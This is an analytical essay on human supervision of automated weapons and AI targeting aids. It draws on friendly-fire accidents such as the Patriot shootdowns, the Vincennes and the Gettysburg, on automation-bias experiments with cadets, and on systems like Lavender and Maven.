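Weapons have no safe default comparable to that of a railway signal, which turns red when it fails because a stationary train is usually safer than a moving one. Stopping a weapon can leave the people it protects exposed, while letting it continue can kill people nobody intended to attack.

| Situation | Danger if the weapon stops | Danger if it continues |
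|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun malfunctions during a missile attack | A missile may kill the crew | The gun may fire at a friendly aircraft |
| The howitzer drone loses its link | Enemy guns survive and keep firing | The drone may attack something its operator would have spared |
| A drone reaches its time limit above a village | It crashes with a live warhead or explodes above houses | It searches with outdated information |
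| A minefield protecting a retreat reaches its deadline | Enemy troops can follow | Civilians may step on mines after the army has left |

If a ship's gun begins to misidentify aircraft, the crew can partially shut it down by switching it from automatic to semi-automatic mode, so that a person must permit each shot. This can reduce the risk of hitting friendly aircraft while keeping some protection against missiles, but it adds a few seconds' delay. That delay may be too long against several fast missiles at once, so the captain has to judge whether missiles or friendly aircraft are the more likely danger at that moment.

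Stopping an attack drone rarely puts its own crew in immediate danger, so an automatic abort is easier to accept. The military objection is that the enemy can exploit it. If jamming reaches 60 of every 100 drones and each jammed drone turns back, the army would have to launch 250 drones for 100 to begin their search. The enemy would also put its jammers beside its most valuable guns, so the drones that got through would tend to find less important targets.

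This objection is strong, but drones that return can fly again. A jammer also reveals its position by transmitting, so the army can attack it with artillery or a radar-hunting weapon such as the Harpy. If a drone continues without a link, its crew can no longer see changes on the ground or correct a mistake. A commander may reasonably accept that risk over open sea or a cleared battlefield and refuse it near a town.

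### Jamming in Ukraine

Ukraine's drone losses show why armed forces want weapons that can continue an attack when their control link is jammed. In May 2023 RUSI, a London defence institute, put those losses at about 10,000 a month and identified Russian electronic warfare as a major cause. Small attack drones are especially vulnerable in the last few hundred metres of their flight, when they fly low and approach jammers mounted on the vehicles they are attacking.

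Many designers responded by automating only this last stretch. The operator marks a target on the video, and software then follows it even if the operator loses the picture. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that such guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At those rates, destroying ten targets would take roughly 13 drones instead of 50 to 100. This saving explains the demand better than general enthusiasm for autonomy does.

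These drones remain semi-autonomous because a person has chosen the target. Ukraine used a similar approach in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones, it says, could adjust their flight after losing the signal, use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact.

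If Ukrainian intelligence is right, Russia's V2U can search for and select a target without a communications link. The Congressional Research Service (2024) gives this ability as a military reason for lethal autonomous weapons in general, since they could operate where communications are degraded or denied and traditional systems may fail.

Some drones can withstand jamming without becoming autonomous. From 2024, both Russia and Ukraine widely used drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them. Radio jamming cannot interrupt the cable's signal, so the operator keeps the video feed and can abort the attack until impact. The cable adds weight, restricts the drone's range and can snag or break, which makes it unsuitable for a large swarm or a long search.

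The experience in Ukraine therefore supports automatic guidance to a chosen target more strongly than automatic choice of targets. If a jammer protects only the area around a gun, an operator can select the gun from outside that area. The case for letting the drone choose its own target is strongest when jamming covers the whole district, or when the drone must fly too far or too low for a radio link. But even automatic guidance to a chosen target weakens the last safeguard, which is the operator's ability to call off the attack. A drone that has lost contact during its final approach will continue towards a truck even if a child runs up to it.

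### When the attack lasts seconds

An order to stop an attack works only if the operator can see the problem, decide and send the command, and the weapon can respond, all before impact. Suppose the howitzer drone begins its dive 600 metres from its target at 50 metres per second, which leaves 12 seconds. The video arrives half a second late. The operator needs six seconds to recognise that the "howitzer" is an excavator and decide to stop. The command takes another half second to arrive, and the drone needs three seconds to pull away. That adds up to ten seconds, so the attack is stopped with two seconds to spare. If the operator spends the first three seconds looking at another drone's video, the total rises to 13 seconds and the order comes too late.

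A close-in gun allows even less time. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers the last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds. Phalanx fires about 75 rounds a second, so a supervisor who needs three and a half seconds to recognise a wrong target and press the button cannot prevent the first 260 or so rounds of continuous fire. The ICRC notes that users of such defensive systems can cancel or suspend an attack when necessary. In a fast engagement, however, cancelling may come too late for the aircraft already under fire and protect only the next one.

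The crew can do more before the engagement begins. If friendly aircraft are due to cross the area, the captain can turn off automatic fire while they pass, provided someone tells the crew about the flight. After a wrong engagement, an order can keep the weapon from repeating the mistake. But if a gun takes on a new object every 20 seconds and the crew needs a minute to realise that it is misidentifying them, the gun may engage three or four objects before anyone intervenes. A large fleet could engage far more in the same minute.

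Designers can also build in time for an operator to object. The howitzer drone could report its chosen target with a picture, then circle for 20 seconds before diving. A parked gun will often still be there, although an alert crew may use the time to shoot at the drone or drive away. A weapon intercepting an incoming missile could not wait that long. The pause would also not help in a valley where communications are jammed, because the picture would not reach the operator.

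## What do past accidents show about human supervision?

People were supervising the weapon in nearly all the best-documented accidents, and in most of them a person approved the mistaken shot. Some crews relied on incorrect information from the system, and the crew of the USS Vincennes misread accurate information. In a South African gun accident, nobody had time to intervene.

Most of these cases involve air defences, which have the longest record of automated operation. The table also includes a false alarm of a nuclear attack that a Soviet officer disbelieved.

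| Case | What the system indicated | What people believed | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet warning centre, 1983 | Five US missiles on their way | Probably a false alarm | A few minutes |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | An aircraft climbing, with a civilian code | A fighter descending towards the ship | Under four minutes |
| Patriot and Tornado, March 2003 | A missile that homes in on radars | The same | About one minute |
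| Patriot and F/A-18, April 2003 | A ballistic missile | The same | Not public |
| Oerlikon gun, 2007 | Nothing unusual | The gun was under control | Seconds at most |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | No sign that the jets were friendly | Anti-ship cruise missiles | About a minute between the two launches |

### A jet that matched the profile of a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for them. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence as their rules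 allowed.

Patriot had classified the Tornado partly by its flight path. The system's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. With only one minute, the crew had little chance of discovering that the criteria were too broad.

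The main safeguard against such a mistake was Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio system that prompts an aircraft to send a coded reply. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The Tornado did not reply in Mode 4, most likely because of a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could not use Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the settings, which the inquiry thought made the accident more likely. But a power failure might have disabled both modes, so Mode 1 was not necessarily an independent safeguard.

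The battery was also working "autonomously", here meaning cut off from the wider network. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry concluded that a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

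Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado too. Its flight path was about to change, and Patriot would then likely have reclassified it. But the US Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not concentrate on teaching them to spot false alarms. A crew that waited would also have risked their lives, since a real anti-radiation missile would have hit their radar.

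US Central Command also investigated the event. It attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder and found that the crew had followed their procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry, by contrast, counted the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot's criteria, rules, training, isolation and IFF procedures.

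### The second Patriot shootdown

On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to its carrier. According to UPI (2003), White had written in his last email home that avoiding American Patriots was one of his main concerns.

Two Patriot batteries mistook a Navy jet for an incoming Iraqi missile, and it was shot down. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers also violated standard launch procedures, though the official summary did not specify which ones or explain why the batteries misidentified the jet. According to Scharre's fuller account in *Army of None*, a headquarters officer saw what looked like a ballistic missile and ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The order was not meant as permission to shoot, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. If this account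 is right, the people involved thought they could still decide whether to fire, when they had already made that decision by bringing the launchers to "ready".

The agreement between the two batteries was weak confirmation because they used the same type of radar and software, so the same fault could cause the same error in both.

Patriot crews had already been seeing false targets. In an account that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter embedded with a battery, described operators wondering whether the incoming ballistic missiles on their screens were real. He was also present when a US F-16 pilot, warned that a radar was targeting him, assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired at the Patriot battery. GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a US Defense Department review of the 1991 Gulf War, records that Patriots fired at false targets in that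 war too. It lists at least 60 other false alarms of missile attack, many of which commanders cancelled within minutes.

### Two aircraft in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, compared these losses with the scale of the campaign. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in 30 days over an area with some 60 Patriot units. In the same period, Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The board judged this a substantial success.

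Patriot destroyed two friendly aircraft in 41,000 friendly flights, a loss rate of one in 20,500. It also engaged nine missiles, so friendly aircraft were two of those 11 targets, or 18 per cent. The two rates differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

At that ratio, a large share of even an accurate system's alarms can be false. Suppose Patriot had detected every missile and misclassified only one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. It would have raised nine true alarms and about four false ones, so roughly three in ten would have been false. A crew that trusted every alarm would have fired at about four friendly aircraft.

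The same ratio makes a missing IFF reply poor evidence of an enemy. If the equipment had failed on just 1 per cent of friendly flights, 410 of them would not have replied. The board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it.

The board attributed part of the problem to a mismatch between Patriot and the conditions of the war. The system was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software, which the board thought necessary against heavy missile attacks. But Iraq fired few missiles, and many coalition aircraft were flying. The board recommended giving operators more control, improving the links between air-defence systems, and setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft. Unlike the other two measures, the corridors make a mistake less likely even when the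 crew is isolated and in a hurry.

### Correct data aboard the USS Vincennes

Giving people more control would not have saved Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later Captain Will Rogers and his crew shot it down, killing all 290 people on board, because they believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

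The ship's Aegis system had measured the flight correctly. The recorded data available to the US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, showed the aircraft climbing steadily and replying with a civilian code. Yet crew members called out falling altitudes, and one reported a military code. According to the inquiry, that crew member had left his equipment set to listen at the airport, where it could pick up a military aircraft on the ground.

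Fogarty thought that stress had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected, which his report called "scenario fulfillment". Some later analysts suspect instead that the displays misled the crew. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and reused the old one for a distant US aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have read accurate, falling altitudes for the wrong aircraft.

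Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He let the aircraft come closer than he had first intended, and his ship sent repeated radio warnings, but these did not reach the pilots in a form they recognised as meant for them. A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged the aircraft harmless but did not challenge the Vincennes before it fired.

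The case supports an argument for more automation, since software that relied on the recorded altitude and code might not have fired on the airliner. But accurate measurements did not prevent Patriot's error, because the system compared the Tornado's flight path with criteria that were too broad. Whether software would have done better than Rogers depends on how its designers and the ship's officers had defined an attack.

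### Five minutes without an order to stop

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew survived by ejecting just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found the ship had also targeted a third jet but not fired at it.

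The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had been attacking the ships with drones and cruise missiles that night. The Gettysburg's crew thought every friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew mistook them for cruise missiles. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier in the evening.

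The ship's IFF was not working either, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew on duty did not know. Their ignorance mattered as much as the fault, because a crew will treat a missing reply as a sign of an enemy unless it knows its IFF is broken. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own equipment.

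The crew also failed to stop the engagement promptly. A voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us", and the strike group's lawyer noticed symbols for friendly aircraft where there should have been a missile. Investigators found that the battle watch captain did not order the ship to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg fired its second missile about a minute after the first, so only an order within that minute could have prevented the second launch.

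The Navy mainly blamed the Gettysburg's commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* quotes the investigators calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also criticised people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too much on the ship's technology. The cruiser had spent only seven of the 45 days before the accident with the strike group whose air defence it directed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists this lack of joint training among the causes, along with a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up when a superior seems to be wrong.

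A different captain might have held fire, but would have had the same equipment. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF software fault also affected other ships, which makes it a common-cause failure, a single flaw that can disable the same safeguard across a fleet. The War Zone reports that the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Twenty years earlier, the Defense Science Board had identified unreliable IFF and poor information sharing as the main shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents in Iraq.

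### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

Published findings on the 2026 cases are much less detailed. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists three US F-15Es lost to friendly fire over Kuwait on 2 March but gives no cause. All six crew members survived. US Central Command at first attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could suggest a missile battery. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet.

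Iran's version, reported in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026), came from three men who said on state television that they had flown into Kuwait to attack a US base and that their intrusion had caused the confusion. Their faces were hidden, and Iran had an obvious interest in the claim.

On 4 December a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that the pilot was in good condition and a full investigation was under way. The preliminary statement did not explain who or what had misidentified the jet.

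If a pilot shot down the F-15Es, the Kuwaiti case shows that people misidentify aircraft even when no automatic air-defence battery is involved. To judge automated defences fairly, we would have to compare them with human crews and pilots in similar conditions, and the public record contains no such comparison.

### A gun that left no time

On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa, a 35-millimetre Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired along the line of neighbouring guns, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. Early news reports suggested that the gun's computer might be at fault, but the official inquiry attributed the accident to a mechanical failure, a small sheared pin.

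The gun's two barrels each fire about 550 shells a minute, or roughly 18 a second in total. If a supervisor had needed two seconds to reach a stop button, the gun would already have fired about 36 shells, so supervision could not have helped the soldiers in the line of fire. A mechanical stop that kept the barrels from turning towards people would have worked without anyone's attention, as would placing each crew where no other gun could hit it.

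Missiles can leave nearly as little time even when people choose the target. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* describes how the US carrier Saratoga mistakenly launched two missiles at a Turkish warship during a NATO exercise in 1992. The ships were about three miles apart, and the missiles hit the Turkish ship's bridge 17 seconds after launch, killing five people, including the commanding officer.

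### Why Stanislav Petrov doubted the alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Soviet investigators later concluded that the satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

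Petrov had independent reasons to doubt the system. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, since attacking with five would only invite retaliation. He also knew that the satellites were new and had faults. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, but this was weaker evidence because missiles so early in flight would still have been below the radars' horizon.

He also had a few minutes to weigh those reasons before he had to report, because a missile from the United States would have taken almost half an hour to arrive. His task was only to report, and other officers would have had to act on a warning before the Soviet Union launched anything, so it is uncertain whether a different answer from Petrov would have led to war.

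Stanislav Petrov made a good but uncertain judgement on the evidence he had. Most of what is known about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later, in which he put his confidence at about fifty-fifty. Had the missiles been real, his report of a false alarm would have deprived Soviet leaders of several minutes of warning.

### What the supervisors did not know

Petrov's main advantage was that he could compare the alarm with what he knew about nuclear strategy and the satellites' faults. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a screen and a missing IFF reply, and had been trained to believe both. Time alone does not explain who made the right decision, since Rogers had more than three times as long as the Patriot crew and was also wrong.

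In two of the cases, a safeguard had failed without the people who relied on it knowing. The Tornado's crew had procedures for flying home without IFF, but to use them they needed to know that it was broken. Recommendations after the accident included making the cockpit warning respond to every type of IFF failure and having each aircraft exchange a test signal with a control authority after take-off. These measures are cheap compared with a new identification system, and they don't require anyone to make a better decision in the last minute.

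Other people's decisions had settled much of the outcome before the crews began their shifts. Programmers had written Patriot's criteria for a generic war, planners had drawn the Tornado's route without taking account of the batteries' likely arcs of fire, and naval commanders had kept the Gettysburg apart from its strike group for weeks. By the final minute, a supervisor mostly had to choose whether to trust earlier work he could not inspect. This is a reason to put more effort into checking settings and equipment beforehand.

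### The long service record and its gaps

Defenders of automated systems can point to more than four decades of service with few known accidents. In one 1989 accident, a ship's Phalanx gun kept firing at the falling wreck of a target drone and hit the USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down a US aircraft that was towing a target, but both crew members survived. The Vincennes shootdown, which a captain approved, killed far more people than all the known Phalanx accidents together.

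The defences have also saved lives, though nobody can count them exactly. Air Force Times reported that the Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times between October 2023 and the day the Gettysburg fired at the F/A-18s. A crew that hesitated over every unidentified object could have lost a ship with hundreds of people on board. On this view, rare friendly-fire losses are acceptable in a system that works, and slowing it down would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

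This argument is strongest for the task the weapons have actually performed, which is shooting at fast objects where few friendly aircraft fly. Years of service are a poor measure of risk, because crews keep automatic fire switched off most of the time. Patriot had been in service for almost twenty years when its weaknesses became clear within a month in the crowded skies of 2003. A better measure is how often a system was free to fire while something friendly was within its reach. If that had happened 10,000 times without a wrong engagement, the 3/*n* rule would put an upper bound of about one in 3,300 on the failure rate. If it had happened only 300 times, the bound would be 1 per cent. No public source gives the true number.

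Secrecy may also make the record look better than it is. The Defense Science Board published only a summary of its report and classified the rest. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the military took more than 20 months to release its findings on White's death. The Navy blacked out many of the conclusions in the Gettysburg report, though some details of that accident had already become public when one pilot's account was posted on social media. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset because nobody seemed to be correcting the problem.

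Near misses are even harder to count. The Gettysburg's targeting of a third jet became public only because the ship had shot down another one. Successful supervision also usually goes unrecorded. When an operator recognises that a system has misidentified an airliner and holds fire, there is no accident to investigate. Accident reports therefore cover the mistakes that supervisors missed, and cannot be used to work out what share of a machine's mistakes supervisors catch.

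## Do people catch the machine's mistakes when they approve targets?

In recent experiments, most military participants resisted a machine's wrong advice, and some also ignored its good advice. But in the experiments with cadets, each person judged only ten or twelve cases, usually with a clear view of the evidence. In war, reviewers may face hundreds of proposed targets and know little about them beyond what the machine displays. No public data show how many errors they catch.

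Experimenters can measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes because they decide which recommendations are wrong. This cannot be measured from accident reports. They look for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

The systems in these experiments, like those that Israel and the United States have used to propose targets, are decision aids, not autonomous weapons. A person must approve each target before anyone attacks it. Their use still tests authorisation, because the safeguard fails if the person approves whatever appears on the screen. An operator who confirms each target for the howitzer drone in its semi-autonomous mode does much the same job. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting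 Cycle*, urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons for this reason.

### Nine thousand people and ten aircraft

Older laboratory work suggested that people defer to machines easily. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 experiment, 35 per cent of participants who were given an AI's answer picked the person it had labelled a terrorist. Nobody in the group without the AI's answer picked that person.

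Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they had ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer and then, in most rounds, received advice that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. They could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

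Participants switched their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the likelihood of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while learning more makes them aware of its limits.

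The switching figures include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they don't count only mistakes. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, little better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help. People who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time on AI advice, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

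### Experiments with military personnel

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. It measured errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

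When the AI was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following it, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians. These estimates adjust for practice scores, which matters because the cadets were much better at the task. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been tested. The difference between the groups does not show that military education had an effect, because the cadets differed from the civilians in many ways besides training and the civilians had taken the survey three years earlier.

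Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably overstates their distrust, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 519 trials, close to the 516 in the analysis.

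Australian researchers tested a task closer to firing a weapon. In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers 12 short films each for *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* The trainees controlled a remote gun that protected a patrol, and could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some films carried labels like those of recognition software, which could be right or wrong. The labels made no significant difference to the share of correct decisions, even when they were accurate. In one series, participants made more mistakes when a person held a camera than when he held a rifle, though an accurate label should prevent that kind of mistake.

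Participants may have ignored the labels because the researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong. With only 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. The fuller report by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes.

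The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a real targeting aid and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

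This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically trust a computer more than a colleague. It is weaker evidence that they catch errors, because a reviewer could trust the system less than they trust an officer and still approve most of the wrong targets that either proposed.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two simulations in which random advice reduced participants' accuracy by about 20 per cent. Participants were more willing to give up a correct identification of an enemy than of a civilian ally, so bad advice to hold fire may be more persuasive than bad advice to shoot.

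Participants in both aircraft studies also committed to an answer before they saw any advice. Someone reviewing a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first and has no earlier judgement to defend.

### Why reviewers miss errors

People can lose the habit of checking a machine that has long been reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If one proposal in 100 is wrong and a reviewer handles 12 an hour, a wrong one appears about once every eight hours. An experiment with ten rounds cannot build up the trust that comes from such long stretches without errors. A more accurate machine may still be safer overall. If ten of 1,000 targets are wrong and reviewers miss them all, ten errors get through, compared with 50 if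 100 are wrong and reviewers catch half.

Time pressure limits which checks are possible. In 20 seconds, a reviewer can see whether a name and photograph match, but cannot ask another unit to check a house again. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched to the AI's answer about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, though these also hid more of the aircraft. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how individual human approval "degrades into rubber-stamping" as the volume of decisions rises.

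People can also lose the skill they need to disagree with the machine, or never acquire it. In the 2023 experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. An analyst who learned the job from a faulty machine's recommendations might likewise repeat its errors in new cases. Dobos and colleagues discuss a broader fear, called moral deskilling, that soldiers who leave difficult choices to software will gradually lose the ability to make them. Whether this happens to military reviewers over the long term is still a hypothesis.

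A display can hide how uncertain a recommendation is. Suppose it gives a score of 0.94 for a suspected fighter, but the score covers only whether a phone belongs to him. If there is a 90 per cent chance that he is a fighter and an 80 per cent chance that he is in the house now, and the three are independent, the chance that all are true is

0.94 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.68.

Software can also remove the alternatives before anyone sees them. War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts a commander who picks the wrong target from several plausible ones with a commander who sees only a single "best" target. The second commander cannot compare that target with the alternatives the software discarded.

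Finally, a reviewer who sees only the machine's evidence can check whether it is consistent, but not whether it is true. If a fighter has given his phone to a cousin, the phone records, the map and the summary may all point to the cousin. The enemy may cause such errors on purpose. *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making*, a research review, warns that adversaries can manipulate information to exploit people's trust in automation.

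### A thousand proposed targets

Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers approve all 900 correct ones.

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Wrong targets approved | Wrong targets as a share of all approved |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 90 | 9.1% |

Without review, 10 per cent of the targets would be wrong, and reviewers who catch only 10 per cent of those errors barely improve on that. But the records would show a human approval for every target in each of the three cases.

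One person can finish the list in about five and a half hours at 20 seconds per review, but needs 83 hours at five minutes per review. Twenty reviewers could do the longer reviews in just over four hours. If the extra time raised the share of errors caught from 10 to 50 per cent, it would prevent 40 wrong attacks, with about two hours of extra work for each. Two hours of a reviewer's time costs little compared with a strike, though some targets will have moved before the review is finished.

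A second reviewer helps less when some errors are invisible in the file both reviewers use. Suppose the machine proposes 100 wrong targets and the first reviewer catches half. If the second independently catches half of the rest, 25 get past both. But suppose 40 of the 100 errors are invisible in the machine's file, perhaps because an old database still lists a sold house as a command post. The first reviewer then catches 50 of the 60 visible errors. A second reviewer with the same skill and file catches five-sixths of the ten visible errors that remain, or about eight, so about 42 wrong targets get past both. Adding more reviewers cannot bring that number below 40 unless one of them has other information.

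The second reviewer may catch even fewer errors if they know that a colleague has already approved the target. Hiding the first decision would remove that influence but would not make the 40 invisible errors easier to see.

### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known allegation of weak review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that helps identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, April 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six unnamed intelligence officers to describe the system's use early in the war in Gaza. According to the extract in Longreads (2024), officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had chosen someone. One source said that reviewers normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, although the army knew that the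 system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

Nover reports in *Israel's lethal AI* that Lavender had identified 37,000 potential targets. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to all of them, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, though this does not show how many were attacked. Checking a target's sex would have caught few of these errors, because a man wrongly marked as a fighter would pass. Spending five minutes on each person on the list would have taken about 3,080 hours, or roughly 19 eight-hour days for a team of 20.

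The Israeli military acknowledges that Lavender exists but disputes this account. In a statement quoted by The Cove, it describes the system as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and maintains that such tools help human analysts rather than replace them. It calls the published figures "baseless in fact". Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they attribute the results to the confidence level commanders had chosen to accept.

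The two accounts explain the failure differently. If reviewers approved people after 20 seconds, the army needed slower and better checks. But careful reviewers could have followed the rules and still approved many wrong targets if commanders knowingly accepted a high risk of error.

Rules on civilian harm raise a similar problem, because a reviewer who identifies every militant correctly does not change how many civilian deaths the rules allow. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, said in an NZ Herald article that the accepted ratio in 2014 was one civilian for one high-level militant. The Israeli group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimony, put the number in the Gaza war at about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member.

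Mimran defends the use of Gospel, another Israeli targeting system. AFCEA reports that he considers it "neither a weapon nor a decision-making system", because commanders may disregard its recommendations. That is correct as a classification, but how much protection this power gives depends on how often commanders use it, and on whether they have enough time and information to know when they should.

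### AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran

The United States has used AI to propose targets on a large scale in its 2026 war with Iran. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage (Al-Monitor, 2026). Its successor, the Maven Smart System, combines data from many sources. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the system to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets by 9 April, according to a US Central Command figure cited by Vision of Humanity.

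Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said people make the final decisions on targets, as The Independent's *Concerns raised over US military 'using AI' in Iran war* (2026) reports. There is no public evidence that Maven attacked anything without approval. But Cooper's assurance and the number of strikes don't show how long reviewers spent on each target, what they could see or how many proposals they rejected.

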